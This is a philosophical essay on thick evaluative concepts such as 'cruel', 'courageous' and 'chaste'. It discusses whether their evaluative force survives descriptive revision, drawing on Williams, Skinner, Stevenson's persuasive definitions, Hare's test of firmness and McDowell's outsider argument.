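# Thick concepts under revision: whether the value can be kept when the description changes

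## What a thick concept is and what can change when one is revised

A thick concept is one whose use normally both evaluates a thing and describes it in some detail. *Cruel*, *courageous* and *lewd* are standard examples. Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and conveys that it made somebody suffer. Someone who calls an act courageous praises it and implies that the agent faced some risk. Calling something lewd usually expresses disapproval of an open sexual display. Thin concepts, such as *good* and *wrong*, evaluate with little or no description. If we hear only that Anna did something wrong, we learn that the speaker disapproves, but not whether Anna stole a bicycle or broke a promise.

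The contrast also applies outside morality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* includes *shrewd*, *gullible* and *banal* among its examples. Philosophers became interested in thick concepts in the second half of the twentieth century, largely because many arguments in ethics assume a clear distinction between facts and values, and the judgment that someone was cruel seems to involve both. People also change their minds about what is cruel, and sometimes about whether being lewd is so bad. Such changes raise a further problem about how the description and the evaluation are related. If they are two things joined together, a community could seemingly change the description and keep the evaluation. It is harder to see what keeping the evaluation would mean if they are one thing.

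### Williams's two marks

The philosopher Bernard Williams named thick concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He seems to have taken the adjective from "thick description", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's phrase for accounts of what people do that include their intentions and purposes. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz then used the phrase for the culturally specific meaning of such details. A thick description in their sense need not evaluate anything. The distinction between thin and thick concepts is older than the label. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, the philosopher R. M. Hare separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words in 1952, and later identified the two groups with the thin and the thick.

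Williams's examples of thick concepts include *coward*, *lie*, *brutality* and *gratitude*. He called such concepts "world-guided" because people who have one can apply it rightly or wrongly, and often agree without discussion on whether it fits a new situation. He also called them "action-guiding" because, when one applies, somebody often has a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. *Infidelity*, the example in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection*, is both. An accusation of infidelity normally gives people reasons to act, and the accuser has to withdraw it if the accused never broke a relevant agreement.

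This account describes typical cases well, but it is problematic as a definition because *good* may have both marks too. Anyone who believes that there are facts about goodness will say that the world guides how we apply *good*. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon considers the reply that thick concepts simply have more empirical content than "right" or "ought". Matti Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, shows why it matters what "more empirical content" means. A philosopher may hold that goodness just is a property that can also be ascribed in descriptive words, such as the property of producing happiness. In that case *good* depends on descriptive facts as much as *cruel* does.

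Rival definitions also fail to exclude thin concepts such as *good*. Allan Gibbard suggested informally that a thick term "praises or condemns an action as having a certain property". Eklund replies that "good" praises an action as having the property of being good. Jonathan Dancy proposed that a thick concept joins a property and an attitude so closely that each is best described through the other. The property is whatever merits the attitude, and the attitude is the fitting one to have toward the property. That could also be true of goodness and approval. Eklund concludes that thickness has to do with a relation to descriptive *concepts*, whatever the properties turn out to be. Even this is too broad, since *good and square* would qualify and nobody counts it as a thick concept. He suspects that a fully general account may be impossible.

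The word "descriptive" is also hard to define neutrally. Non-cognitivists hold that evaluative words mainly express attitudes, such as approval, that are neither true nor false. Cognitivists hold that these words express beliefs. A definition that contrasts describing a thing with expressing an attitude to it therefore assumes the non-cognitivists' view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy falls back on Frank Jackson's suggestion to make a big list of the terms that people would generally put on the "is" side of the line between *is* and *ought*, and count all the rest as evaluative. It is unclear whether "honest" would be on that list.

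Simon Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, rejects the sharp line. He holds that *wicked* is as wholly evaluative as *bad*, only more specific, and that anyone who speaks of mixing evaluation with description already concedes too much to those who want to separate them. He also counts *macabre* and *grotesque* as evaluative concepts, even though speakers sometimes apply them without taking a stand for or against anything. A definition in terms of what people *normally* do with a thick concept leaves these disputes open. It does not imply that the concept has two ingredients, or settle whether the condemnation in "cruel" is part of the word's meaning or only a regular feature of how people use it.

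### Words, criteria and extensions

A word is distinct from the concept it expresses. Quentin Skinner (2005), in *Язык и политические изменения*, the Russian translation of his 1989 essay "Language and Political Change", illustrates this with Milton. Milton clearly thought originality was important in a poet, and he opened *Paradise Lost* by saying that nobody had yet attempted its subject in prose or rhyme. He had the concept of originality, although the word entered English about a century after his death. Skinner thinks a community may also go on using a very general term such as "being" or "infinity" when no concept corresponds to the common usage. So people who have used the word "cruel" over two centuries may not all have had the same concept, and people who adopt a new word may still have the old concept.

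A concept's criteria are the conditions a thing must meet to fall under it, and its extension is everything it correctly applies to. Concepts with different criteria can share an extension. *Water* and *H2O* plausibly apply to the same things by different criteria, since people could tell water from wine long before anyone had heard of hydrogen.

Skinner sets out some of the criteria for *courageous*. The act must be voluntary, and the agent must face a danger, recognize it as one and understand the possible consequences of acting. People can agree on these criteria but disagree about whether a particular act meets them. If someone meets a painful death with a smile, an admirer may call this courageous, while a critic may answer that the dying person is not, strictly speaking, facing a danger, so "fortitude" would be the better word. They might also disagree about whether a spectator who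 leaves his seat to take over from the lion tamer is courageous or just reckless. Someone could understand the criteria and how to apply them but still misuse the word because they don't know that its valence is positive, meaning that people use it to express admiration.

### Three kinds of revision

Each of the things a competent speaker has to know can change while the others stay the same. A *correction* is a change of view about which cases fall under a concept, with its criteria unchanged. A *change of criteria* is a change in the conditions for falling under the concept. A *change of value* is the loss, weakening or reversal of the evaluation while the description stays the same. Skinner distinguishes nearly the same kinds of dispute and complains that critics and philosophers tend to treat them all as disputes about meaning.

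His example of an attempted correction is the claim that wives in ordinary middle-class families are an exploited class. People who make this claim use "exploited" in its old sense, and the accusation has force only if they do. They mean that anyone who looked honestly at family life would see that the word, in that sense, fits.

Speakers can change the value of a concept in several ways. Some stop using the word, as happened with "gentleman". People who reject the usual evaluation of *lewd*, and so regard it as an objectionable thick concept, also tend to stop using it. Others keep the word but drop the evaluation, as many people now do when they speak of a "civilization" without ranking it above any other. The evaluation can also reverse. In a more confidently rationalist age, people called a story mythological to expose it as false, whereas some later writers use "myth" to praise a version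 of reality as truer and deeper than the everyday one.

Changes of criteria bear most directly on whether a value can survive a new description, and Skinner's history of the word "commodity" is discouraging. People once called something a commodity to praise it for meeting somebody's wants. Early English capitalists applied the word to whatever they produced for sale, hoping to keep the praise, but the old sense died out and "commodity" now means an article of trade, good or bad. Skinner infers that a term inevitably loses its evaluative force when new criteria become standard. One example cannot support that generalization, and he weakens it himself by allowing that the force sometimes survives in a different and usually feebler form. But the example does show that a word can lose its evaluative force in this way.

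It also shows how one kind of revision can begin as another. In the late sixteenth century, defenders of commerce began to call punctual and exacting conduct "religious". They meant this as a correction, to persuade people that such conduct really was a form of piety. Most speakers saw no piety in it and assumed that the word had acquired a second sense, which we still use when we say that somebody attends meetings religiously.

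### The crab case

The three kinds of revision rarely occur separately in history, so an invented case helps. The members of an imaginary fishing community call it cruel to hurt a dog needlessly. They also boil crabs alive, although they could easily kill them first, and nobody has ever called this cruel. They use "cruel" to mean, roughly, deliberately causing needless pain to a creature that can feel it, and they have always assumed that crabs cannot feel pain.

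Then they learn that crabs feel pain, and they begin to call the boiling cruel. This is a correction. The criteria for cruelty and the condemnation are unchanged, but the community now recognizes more acts as cruel. The concept's extension hasn't changed either, because boiling live crabs met the criteria all along and the community was wrong about it.

That conclusion depends on what the criteria for "cruel" were before the discovery. If "cruel" had meant hurting animals that share people's homes, the discovery about crabs would have corrected nothing, and the villagers would have had to adopt new criteria to call the boiling cruel. An observer who heard only that they now call it cruel could not tell which had happened. It would help to know whether the villagers think they used to be mistaken or think they have decided to use the word more widely. Real communities seldom write down their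 criteria in advance, and some may have no settled answer to that question.

A generation later, the community starts to call careless neglect cruel. A man who forgets his dog for three days, or leaves a bucket of crabs to dry out in the sun, now counts as cruel, though his grandparents would have called him thoughtless. The community has changed its criteria by dropping the requirement that the pain be deliberate, without discovering any new facts about such cases. This time the extension of "cruel" does grow. The old cases still count as cruel, and the valence is still negative.

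Yet the valence can remain negative for two different reasons. The villagers may have already come to think neglect as bad as deliberate torment and then widened the word to match, in which case they judged the new cases on their merits. Or they may have widened the word first, perhaps to simplify the law, and their horror at torment then spread to neglect because both now had the same name. In that case the old condemnation was transferred to a new description, and someone could fairly ask whether the forgetful man deserves it.

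Much later, the descendants of these people come to admire cruelty as a kind of strength. They still agree with their ancestors about which acts are cruel, including boiling live crabs and forgetting the dog. The cases and the criteria have stayed the same, but the evaluation has reversed. A record of which acts each generation called cruel would show no difference between them. One would have to find out how each generation treated people who did these things, such as whether they shunned or promoted a man who boiled live crabs.

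Do the descendants still have the concept *cruel*? Williams thought that reflection on a way of life tends to make people give up its traditional concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people might instead keep a concept and give it a new evaluative point. If they can, the old evaluation was never essential to the concept.

### Why the structure of a concept does not settle the matter

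Separability is the thesis that a thick concept has distinct evaluative and descriptive components. Inseparability is the thesis that a thick concept is a single content that cannot be divided in this way. Williams opposed a simple form of Separability, which he found in Hare. On this view, the descriptive content determines what the concept applies to, and the concept has a "prescriptive flag" attached.

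These theses don't settle whether the value can be kept when the description changes. Even if the value is a flag, people may not be able to move it to a new description, and a concept with no parts may still keep its value through some changes to its description.

Separability shows at most that condemnation *could* accompany a new description. Whether it will depends on the people who revise the concept, and when merchants praised their wares as commodities, the praise did not carry over to the new description. Analysing *cruel* into components also cannot settle whether condemnation should accompany the new description, which is a moral question. Distinct components may also depend on each other. A defender of Separability can hold that the evaluation helps to determine which things fall under the concept, and can therefore deny that *cruel* has a descriptive equivalent, a purely non-evaluative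 description with the same extension. On that view, the descendants who admire cruelty may not be able to reverse the evaluation without changing which cases count as cruel.

Inseparability also leaves open whether the value stays the same after a revision. The villagers who began to condemn neglect may have replaced one undivided concept with another, and both can be negative. Even if they did, we can still say what changed. Eklund points out that even if nobody can analyze *knowledge* into simpler concepts, knowing something still entails that it is true. In the same way, *cruel* might have no separable descriptive part and still entail that somebody suffers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Inseparability is strictly compatible even with thick concepts having descriptive equivalents, though its defenders rarely accept them.

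A defender of Inseparability might say that the descendants have lost the concept and kept only the word. Kirchin defends Inseparability but need not say this, because he holds that the same thick concept can express a favorable stance on one occasion and an unfavorable one on another. On his view, a reversal of valence does not by itself show that people have exchanged one concept for another.

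## Stevenson and Hare on moving a value to a new description

One way to move a value to a new description is to redefine the word that expresses it. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1938) named this practice in his essay "Persuasive Definitions" (translated into Polish as *Definicje perswazyjne*). A persuasive definition, which a speaker may give deliberately or without realizing it, changes what people favor or oppose by giving a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotive meaning roughly as it was. A word's emotive meaning is its tendency to express and arouse attitudes such as admiration or contempt. Stevenson was an emotivist who held that moral judgments consist at least partly of such attitudes, so he treated the two kinds of meaning as distinct.

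### The redefinition of "culture"

Stevenson's main example is an invented community in which "cultured" at first meant little more than widely read and acquainted with the arts. People there came to esteem these qualities and to compliment others by dwelling on their culture, until it seemed unnatural to use the word except as praise. The word then began to stir feelings directly, as well as through what it described, because it reminded hearers of the smiles and tones of voice that usually went with it. Anyone introducing a public speaker would call him a man of culture. Calling him widely read and acquainted with the arts would have given the audience the same information but less reason to warm to him.

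As "cultured" came to express stronger praise, its descriptive meaning became vaguer. When people admired someone for some of the qualities it described, though he lacked the others, they called him cultured as a metaphor. After enough of these compliments, speakers lost track of where the literal use ended and were no longer sure that a cultured person had to know about the arts.

Suppose that one member of the community values reading and museum visits only because they can develop imaginative sensitivity. He thinks that reading often fails to develop it and that there are other ways to do so. It bothers him that his neighbors praise the reading and hardly notice the sensitivity, so he announces that "culture" really means imaginative sensitivity, although nobody has ever used the word that way. Stevenson denies that this man is reporting usage or analyzing a concept that people already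 have. The man is proposing new criteria for the word, though he presents them as a correction. He wants people to apply this flattering word to sensitivity instead of wide reading, and he expects their admiration to follow.

The history of the word makes this easier. The word came to express praise because of the old description, but the praise is now strong enough to persist without it. The old description has become so vague that the new one feels natural, and hearers don't notice they are being influenced. The habit of speaking in the new way then helps to maintain the new attitude. Stevenson thinks that the adjectives "real" and "true" are often signs of such definitions. One of his examples concerns a standard thick concept: courage, in the true sense, is standing up to public opinion.

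The same man could have left the description alone and attacked the praise, by saying that culture is fool's gold and imaginative sensitivity is the genuine metal. "Culture" would still mean wide reading, but people would now say it with some scorn. Stevenson thinks this change of value can redirect admiration as well as a persuasive definition can. He does not count it as one, because the speaker relies on metaphor and tone of voice instead of a new descriptive meaning. He later called it a persuasive "quasi-definition", as Aberdein (1997) notes in *Persuasive Definition*.

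Stevenson finds both moves in Plato's *Republic*. In the first book, Socrates and Thrasymachus argue about whether justice is a virtue or a vice, and Socrates afterwards regrets discussing this before finding out what justice is. Stevenson thinks the argument was necessary. If Thrasymachus had made "justice" a term of contempt, the contempt would have passed to any new description Socrates gave the word. Because "justice" is still a term of praise, Socrates can then define justice in a city, in the fourth book, as each class doing its own work. Stevenson considers this a persuasive definition in favor of an aristocratic class system.

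He also points out that a change of meaning can be the effect of a change in attitude instead of its cause. In the 1930s, people who were already indignant about events in Germany began to use "fascist" as a term of abuse. The two histories of the villagers who call neglect cruel differ in the same way. The word's new use changed their attitude only if they widened the word first. That case resembles a persuasive definition, although nobody set out to persuade them.

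### Two dispositions in one word

Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* (1944) contains a theory of how praise could outlast the description it grew from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains, he thought of a word's meaning as a set of dispositions, which he compared to coffee's power to stimulate. How much a cup of coffee wakes someone up depends on how tired he is and on the state of his stomach and nerves, but we still say the coffee has one fairly stable power. Similarly, "hooray" may express great excitement at a football game and very little elsewhere without changing its meaning.

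A word's descriptive meaning is its disposition to express and produce beliefs and other cognitive states, and its emotive meaning is its disposition to express and produce attitudes. Both come from long use, which conditions how speakers and hearers respond to the word. "That was courageous" leads hearers to believe that somebody acted in spite of fear, and also tends to make them admire him. If they already know that he was afraid, the speaker is probably using the word mainly to get them to admire him.

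Stevenson called emotive meaning *independent* to the extent that it does not depend on descriptive meaning. The emotive meaning of "hooray" is almost completely independent, since the word describes nothing. But the praise in "democracy" may have arisen from people's liking for the kind of government the word describes. Stevenson thought that if people came to dislike some features of that government, they might either keep using the word for the same kind of government and let the praise weaken, or keep the praise and let the word come to describe only the features they still liked. He also thought that emotive meaning has a certain inertia, so it can survive a change in the description that produced it.

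The theory explains how a value could survive a new description, but it is much less useful for predicting when one will. We can call the praise in "democracy" independent of the description if it survives and dependent if it fades, but without a way to measure independence beforehand, this only redescribes what happened. Stevenson adds in his 1938 essay that persuasion seldom works unless the hearers are already close to changing their attitudes, and that much depends on their beliefs about the facts and their respect for the speaker. The definition gives them a last push and helps them remember the attitude they reached. But then the new word may have contributed little to the change, even when the praise follows it.

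The account does not depend on emotivism. Aberdein restates it using the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and tone, where tone is the part of a word's meaning that doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. A persuasive definition is then any argument that tries to gain an advantage by changing a word's sense or reference while preserving its tone. Oya, introducing a Spanish translation of the essay, holds that the analysis requires only that a word's evaluative load can survive a change in its factual meaning. A defender of Inseparability could agree that people sometimes keep using a redefined word as praise, and still deny that the praise was ever a separate part of the old concept.

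In *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, Fabrizio Macagno and Douglas Walton (2008) offer a rival explanation of why such definitions persuade. They object that if emotive meaning is just an effect on hearers, a word will have different meanings for different people. Stevenson's dispositions partly answer this, since a stable disposition can have varying effects. Macagno and Walton think that evaluative words persuade through implicit arguments, which hearers may not notice, and this explanation does not need such dispositions. For example, when someone calls a friend cultured and takes for granted that culture is admirable, the hearer concludes that the friend is admirable.

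On this account, a persuasive definition changes the classification and leaves the value judgment unexamined. When "culture" meant wide reading, the community had accepted that wide reading is admirable. After the redefinition, the same sentence, "Culture is admirable," means that imaginative sensitivity is admirable. That claim needs a new defense, because the community's earlier reasons may not support it at all.

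### When hearers notice the change

In the story about culture, the definition works because nobody notices it, and Stevenson says it would fail if the hearers realized that someone was influencing them. His historical example is Spinoza, who used the word "God" for the single substance of which everything else is a modification. Spinoza probably believed that there is no God in the ordinary sense, only Substance and its modifications, but saying so would have left his readers with nothing to revere. He kept the word because he hoped to direct their awe to Substance. But the new description was too different from the old one to go unnoticed, and orthodox readers soon decided that his God was a God in emotive meaning only.

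So those readers withheld their reverence once they saw that Spinoza had redefined "God". Yet Stevenson also mentions that Spinoza, first seen as an atheist, was later seen as a man intoxicated with God. The later readers presumably knew that his God was unusual, so people can notice that a word has been redefined and still keep their attitude toward what it names.

A Latin example that Stevenson takes from the linguist Hanns Oertel supports the same conclusion. The word *amica*, a female friend, also came to mean "concubine". It kept part of its friendly meaning, and Stevenson thinks this helped to remove some of the stigma from concubines. If he is right, some of the warmth survived without anyone being fooled, since people who used the word tactfully knew whom they were talking about. But he gives no independent evidence of what Romans thought of concubines before and after the change,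 and a polite word can spread simply because people want to be polite. His example from Leonard Bloomfield has the same weakness. A builder calls unoccupied houses "homes" because the word sounds warmer, and the rest of us copy him. This shows that the word acquired new uses, but not that we feel about an empty house as we do about a home.

A deeper difficulty is that the more independent emotive meaning is of description, the less it resembles a judgment about the thing described. Suppose the praise in "culture" survived any change in what the word described. People would then admire imaginative sensitivity because it was called culture, and would admire skill at cards equally if the word had been applied to that instead. This seems like a conditioned response to a sound, and it is hard to see why it should count as a favorable evaluation of sensitivity. If people instead admire culture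 because of what they take it to be, they are judging the thing itself, but then their admiration should change when they learn that the word now stands for something else.

Stevenson's theory allows him a partial answer. Independence is a matter of degree, and he never held that a word's emotive meaning is the only cause of anyone's attitude. Some attitudes probably are blind for a while. For example, a person can go on feeling respect at the word "professor" after learning that a college gives the title to everyone. But this gives no reason to expect the respect to last once he has met the professors, and if it does last, he may have found something in them to respect.

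A related dispute shows how Stevenson might have separated the psychological question from the moral one. In 1950 his colleague Richard Brandt objected that the emotive theory treats anything that moves people as ethically relevant. An example is a man who turns against socialized medicine because he realizes that approving of it would get him thrown out of his favorite club. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Stevenson replied that to call a reason relevant is sometimes to say that it *ought* to make a difference. That is a moral judgment, and Stevenson was only trying to understand how people reach such judgments. He could say the same about praise that stays with a word when its description changes. His theory explains why the praise carries over, but whether it should is for us to judge. The reply does not remove the difficulty about blindness, because it doesn't explain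 how a response that would attach to anything with the right name can be an evaluation of this thing in particular.

### Tricks and reasoned proposals

Stevenson does not think persuasive definitions are always dishonest. When nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was not a poet, they were using "poet" in a narrow sense to deprive him of an honorable name. Stevenson thinks the dispute is more than a matter of definition, since nobody could sensibly settle it by tossing a coin. A reader has to know Pope's work and find out whether he shares the critics' low opinion of it. The critics may also have seen real differences between Pope and Shakespeare that earlier readers had overlooked.

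Stevenson's fullest account of how facts bear on such disputes concerns two people who disagree about whether a law is just. The first person calls a law just if it has consequences A and B, and the second if it has consequences B and C. They investigate and agree that the law leads to A and B but not to C. Each was right from the start by his own definition. Although they now agree about the consequences, one still favors the law and the other still opposes it, and each insists that his own definition is the true meaning of "just".

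The second person may still accept the other definition if he discovers that C itself leads to things he dislikes, or that A has further effects he welcomes. Stevenson allows that two people might trace every consequence of the law and still disagree, and then only exhortation could bring them together. Even so, the example shows that someone can have reasons for a persuasive definition and give them openly.

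One suggestion is that a persuasive definition is a trick because the speaker shapes it to fit a case he has already decided. In the *Ethics and Language* version of the culture example, one person says that a mutual friend lacks culture, because he has little education and makes few literary references. The other replies that the friend has true culture, because he is imaginative and original. ICAR's *Definition (4)*, an entry in a reference work on argumentation, grants that the second speaker seems to have shaped his definition to fit his verdict. But the first speaker also relies on a definition that suits his verdict, and it looks like the plain truth only because it is traditional and has prestige. In ICAR's view, Stevenson takes the first speaker's side by treating only the second as a persuader. The second speaker may simply be using a sense of "culture" that later becomes common.

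Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed a test, based on vagueness, for whether a persuasive definition is legitimate. A vague word has clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases. On his test, a definition is illegitimate if it turns a clear case into a clear non-case, or the reverse, and legitimate if it settles borderline cases on the basis of an independent theory. Aberdein objects that this is circular, because a new theory of a word makes new cases debatable, and its proponent can then claim to be settling borderline cases that the theory itself created. Requiring the cases to have been borderline already would avoid this problem but exclude too many definitions. Aberdein's counterexample is a remark attributed to Gandhi, that in a true victory the defeated do not hate the victor. The word "victory" was not especially unclear before this remark, yet the remark seems perfectly fair.

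Aberdein suggests looking instead at what the speaker does for the hearer. A speaker who offers a persuasive definition in effect promises an argument. The definition is legitimate if the speaker makes clear that it depends on a theory, justifies the new use, and preserves some core of the old meaning. How much justification is needed depends on what the speaker is doing. An aphorism like Gandhi's needs little, but an argument that depends entirely on the new definition needs a good deal.

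Aberdein applies this to a dispute about "rape". Some radical feminists extended the word to any intercourse that the woman had not initiated out of genuine desire. Their critics called this an illegitimate persuasive definition. Aberdein argues that it sometimes is. Speakers mislead their audience if they let it assume the usual sense of the word and profit from the confusion, but not if they state the definition and explain why their theory supports it.

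This test also treats the villagers fairly. A reformer who tells them that neglect is "really" cruel, and relies on their old horror of cruelty to persuade them, takes advantage of them. If she admits that nobody used to call neglect cruel, and argues that a forgotten dog suffers as much as a beaten one, they can accept or reject her argument. They may also ask whether they would still be talking about cruelty. Stevenson responded to this worry in *Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* by comparing a child with the man he becomes.

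Openness makes persuasion harder, though. According to Stevenson, the old praise or blame stays with the word most easily when nobody notices the change in its meaning. Once the reformer has explained the change, the villagers' condemnation of neglect depends mainly on her argument about suffering. The word "cruel" may get them to take the argument seriously and help them remember its conclusion, but if the argument is bad, they have no reason to keep condemning neglect.

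### Hare's test of firmness

In Stevenson's theory, either the descriptive or the emotive meaning of a word can change. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare tried to say which one will by distinguishing primarily from secondarily evaluative words, according to whether the evaluative or the descriptive meaning is more firmly attached to the word.

Hare's main example of a primarily evaluative word is "good". We use it to commend cars, pictures and people, though for different qualities in each case. We can also use its commending force to change our standards. If drivers came to prefer small, economical cars, they could stop calling large ones good and still use the word to commend. "Tidy" and "industrious" normally commend too, but we can say without irony that somebody is too tidy or too industrious. Hare concluded that the descriptive meaning of these words is more firmly attached than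 their evaluative meaning, and called them secondarily evaluative.

Hare used the distinction between primarily and secondarily evaluative words again in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). If people stop valuing what a word describes, they will start applying a primarily evaluative word to other things, but they will keep applying a secondarily evaluative word to the same things without meaning it as praise. For example, people who lost their respect for hard work would still call hard workers industrious. Someone who admired idleness would convince nobody that lying in the sun is true industriousness.

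Hare classed thick words as secondarily evaluative, so he would expect a community that revises its values to keep the old descriptions and drop or reverse the evaluations. The villagers' descendants do this when they come to admire cruelty and still call the same acts cruel. The history of "commodity" also fits, since the word stopped expressing praise.

Stevenson's "culture" is the opposite case. By the time the man redefines it, the praise is so well established and the description so vague that his neighbors give up the description first. One could reply that "culture" had become a primarily evaluative word by then. Hare did allow words to change groups. He thought that a primarily evaluative word becomes secondarily evaluative as the standard behind it hardens into a convention, and that nobody can say exactly when this happens. In Stevenson's story the word changes in the other direction,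 from a nearly pure description to a term of praise with hardly any fixed description. The result of the firmness test therefore holds only for a particular community at a particular time.

The two accounts are closer than they look, because a thick word can keep its value through a limited change in its description. Stevenson's example is courage as standing up to public opinion, which people do admire and call moral courage. Much of the old description remains, because somebody who defies public opinion still knowingly risks something, such as his job or his friends. Nothing similar remains when someone applies "industrious" to lying in the sun. Perhaps Hare's test measures how much of its description a word can lose before people stop hearing it as praise. Neither he nor Stevenson offered a way to measure that except by imagining what speakers would say.

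Hare's account also faces a challenge from Philippa Foot, who argued that speakers are not free to withhold the evaluation in a word such as "rude". Hare replied to her in 1963. He also has to assume that people who no longer condemn cruelty could still work out which new acts the word "cruel" covers.

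## McDowell's argument that an outsider could not apply the concept

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell attacked the assumption that someone who does not condemn cruelty could still work out which new acts are cruel. He was writing against Hare and against J. L. Mackie, who held that there are no values in the world and that people project their attitudes onto it. Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that McDowell thought both men had to divide every value judgment into two parts. One is a sensitivity to some feature that things have regardless of how anyone feels about them, and the other is a tendency to take a certain attitude to things with that feature. McDowell called this division "disentangling".

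Gibbard later invented an example of how a concept would work if it did divide in this way. The Kumi, an imaginary tribe, call an act *gopa* when someone braves danger to kill a member of another group. They first conclude from what they observe that an act is gopa, and then they glory in it. If that is all there is to the concept, a visitor who finds such killings appalling could use the word as accurately as the Kumi do, just by checking who the victim was and whether the killer was in danger.

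McDowell thought that real concepts of virtue are different. He imagined a fairly close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider, someone who does not share the evaluative outlook behind the concept even in imagination. Applied to *chaste*, the example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument runs as follows:

1. If *chaste* divides into an attitude and a value-free description that covers exactly the same things, then an outsider could master the extension of *chaste* without grasping its evaluative point.
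2. No outsider could do this.
3. So *chaste* does not divide in this way.

Mastering a word's extension takes more than memorizing a list of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes McDowell to mean that someone who has mastered it can apply the word correctly to new cases and recognize her own errors in using it. A visitor might know everyone the community called chaste last year, but she wouldn't have mastered the word if she had no idea what to say about a widow who remarries.

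The villagers' criteria for cruelty make it plausible that an outsider would fail to apply the concept. "Deliberately causing needless pain" looks like a description that anyone could apply, but that depends on what "needless" means. If pain is needless when it does not serve the agent's purpose, then a torturer who wants a confession causes no needless pain, because he needs the pain to get it. If pain is instead needless when it serves no purpose worth the pain, then the outsider has to know which purposes the villagers consider worth it. A villager is cruel if he makes his dog fight for a bet, but not if he pulls out its infected tooth. In both cases the outsider sees a man who lets a dog suffer to get something he wants.

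In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom defends McDowell with a similar example about courage. If courage were strength and determination in the face of conflict, a man trying to read in a hospital ward could show it by slapping all the crying babies until they were quiet. Croom thinks only an evaluative outlook reveals that this is not courage. But the man faces no danger, so Skinner's criteria for *courageous* would exclude him without anyone judging his conduct. Croom's other example, a racist who shows determination in abusing people he despises, is harder to exclude if his victims might hit back. Even so, such cases show only that a particular description is too crude, and Hare could reply that a longer one would do better.

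### Going on in the same way

The claim that no outsider could succeed also faces a dilemma. If the acts that the villagers call cruel have something in common, an outsider should be able to find out what it is. If they have nothing in common, the villagers seem to be applying the word on a whim. McDowell tried to escape this dilemma with the help of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule.

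McDowell opposed the picture of a rule as a pair of rails that already run through every future case, however people are inclined to react, and of understanding the rule as having a mental mechanism that engages with the rails. Croom illustrates the trouble with the example of Jones, a boy who has solved many addition problems correctly, all with numbers below 57. We say that he has grasped addition, but his answers also fit a rule that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 7 in all other cases. If Jones now says that 67 plus 92 is 7, and insists that he is going on as before, nothing in his earlier answers contradicts him. So the answers that lead us to credit him with a mental mechanism for addition fit countless other mechanisms equally well. McDowell concluded that the supposed mechanism is idle, because it gives us no more confidence about what Jones will do next than his answers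 already gave us.

Giving Jones a further rule for interpreting the original one would not help, because he could misapply that too. Nor can his rule be whatever he is disposed to do, since he could then never get a sum wrong. We rely on his training and on the fact that people with similar training and natural reactions tend to apply the rule in the same way. They can still correct one another, so what the rule requires is not up to each person to decide.

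McDowell suggests that evaluative concepts work the same way. The villagers learn from their parents to be horrified by certain acts, and they rely on this horror to recognize a new act as the same kind. Their use of "cruel" can be consistent, and any one of them can be mistaken, even if there is no pattern that an outsider could follow.

This explains how an outsider might fail, but does not establish that she would. The reasoning about Jones applies to every concept, including *square*, and nobody needs a moral outlook to sort squares from circles. People need shared reactions to go on applying a concept in the same way, but it does not follow which reactions they need for which concept. McDowell needs the further claim that people cannot apply *cruel* without evaluative reactions. Croom thinks that the remarks on rules discredit non-cognitivism as a whole. Roberts interprets them more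 modestly, as an attempt to remove the prejudice that people use an evaluative word rationally only if their use is based on a value-free classification. Roberts's interpretation seems right, since someone can give up the picture of rails and still think that cruel acts have a value-free feature in common.

### The assumption of a descriptive equivalent

The argument applies only to theories on which a thick concept has a descriptive equivalent, such as Hare's and, according to Roberts, Stevenson's. She illustrates their kind of analysis with the word "tactful". On this analysis, an act is tactful if and only if it has a certain set of value-free features, T, and is good because it has them. Hare held that anyone who judges one act good because it is T must, to be consistent, judge every other T act good. So once the community has made that judgment, an outsider who could detect T could pick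 out the tactful acts by T alone.

A defender of Separability can reject Hare's requirement. To fall under the concept, an act must then be T and be good because it is T, but T acts may be good in some circumstances and not in others, in ways that no manageable set of principles could capture. Roberts uses Simon Blackburn's example of people who say "fat" with a sneer. They might not apply the word to the tenor Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him too much in other ways. The word still has two components, a description and an expression of contempt, but the contempt helps to determine whom the word applies to. An outsider who applied it to every fat person would wrongly apply it to Pavarotti. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka avoid the argument differently, with analyses that specify the description only in part and leave the rest to evaluation.

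Cognitivists can answer the argument more simply. If *morally good* is one component of *chaste*, and goodness is a real property, then goodness can help to determine which people are chaste. An outsider who could not master "chaste" would then be someone who did not accept, even in imagination, the point of calling anything morally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a person very strange, though not impossible. Her failure would be no evidence that *chaste* lacks components, because she would be missing one of them.

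A defender of Inseparability might accept that *chaste* has a descriptive equivalent. An outsider could then follow that description, so McDowell's argument would count against this view as much as against Hare's.

Gerald Lang rejects the premise about mastery for another reason. He denies that being able to separate the description from the attitude is enough to master the extension. Croom replies that Lang has misunderstood McDowell, who claims only that if the separation is possible, an outsider should *in principle* be able to master the extension. Croom's reply doesn't completely remove the difficulty, because a description might cover exactly the right acts and still be too complicated for anyone to discover by watching the insiders. McDowell himself allowed for something similar. He said that if a neutral word were coined for the things under an evaluative concept, people might be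 able to learn it only by first mastering the evaluative one.

In that case a neutral word for the chaste would exist, but no outsider could use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deals with this by requiring that the descriptive equivalent be independently intelligible, so that a person can understand it without relying on the thick concept. This requirement makes the premise plausible, but it also gives a defender of Separability another way to avoid it. The defender can accept that *chaste* has a descriptive component but deny that anyone could pick out exactly the chaste in independently intelligible terms.

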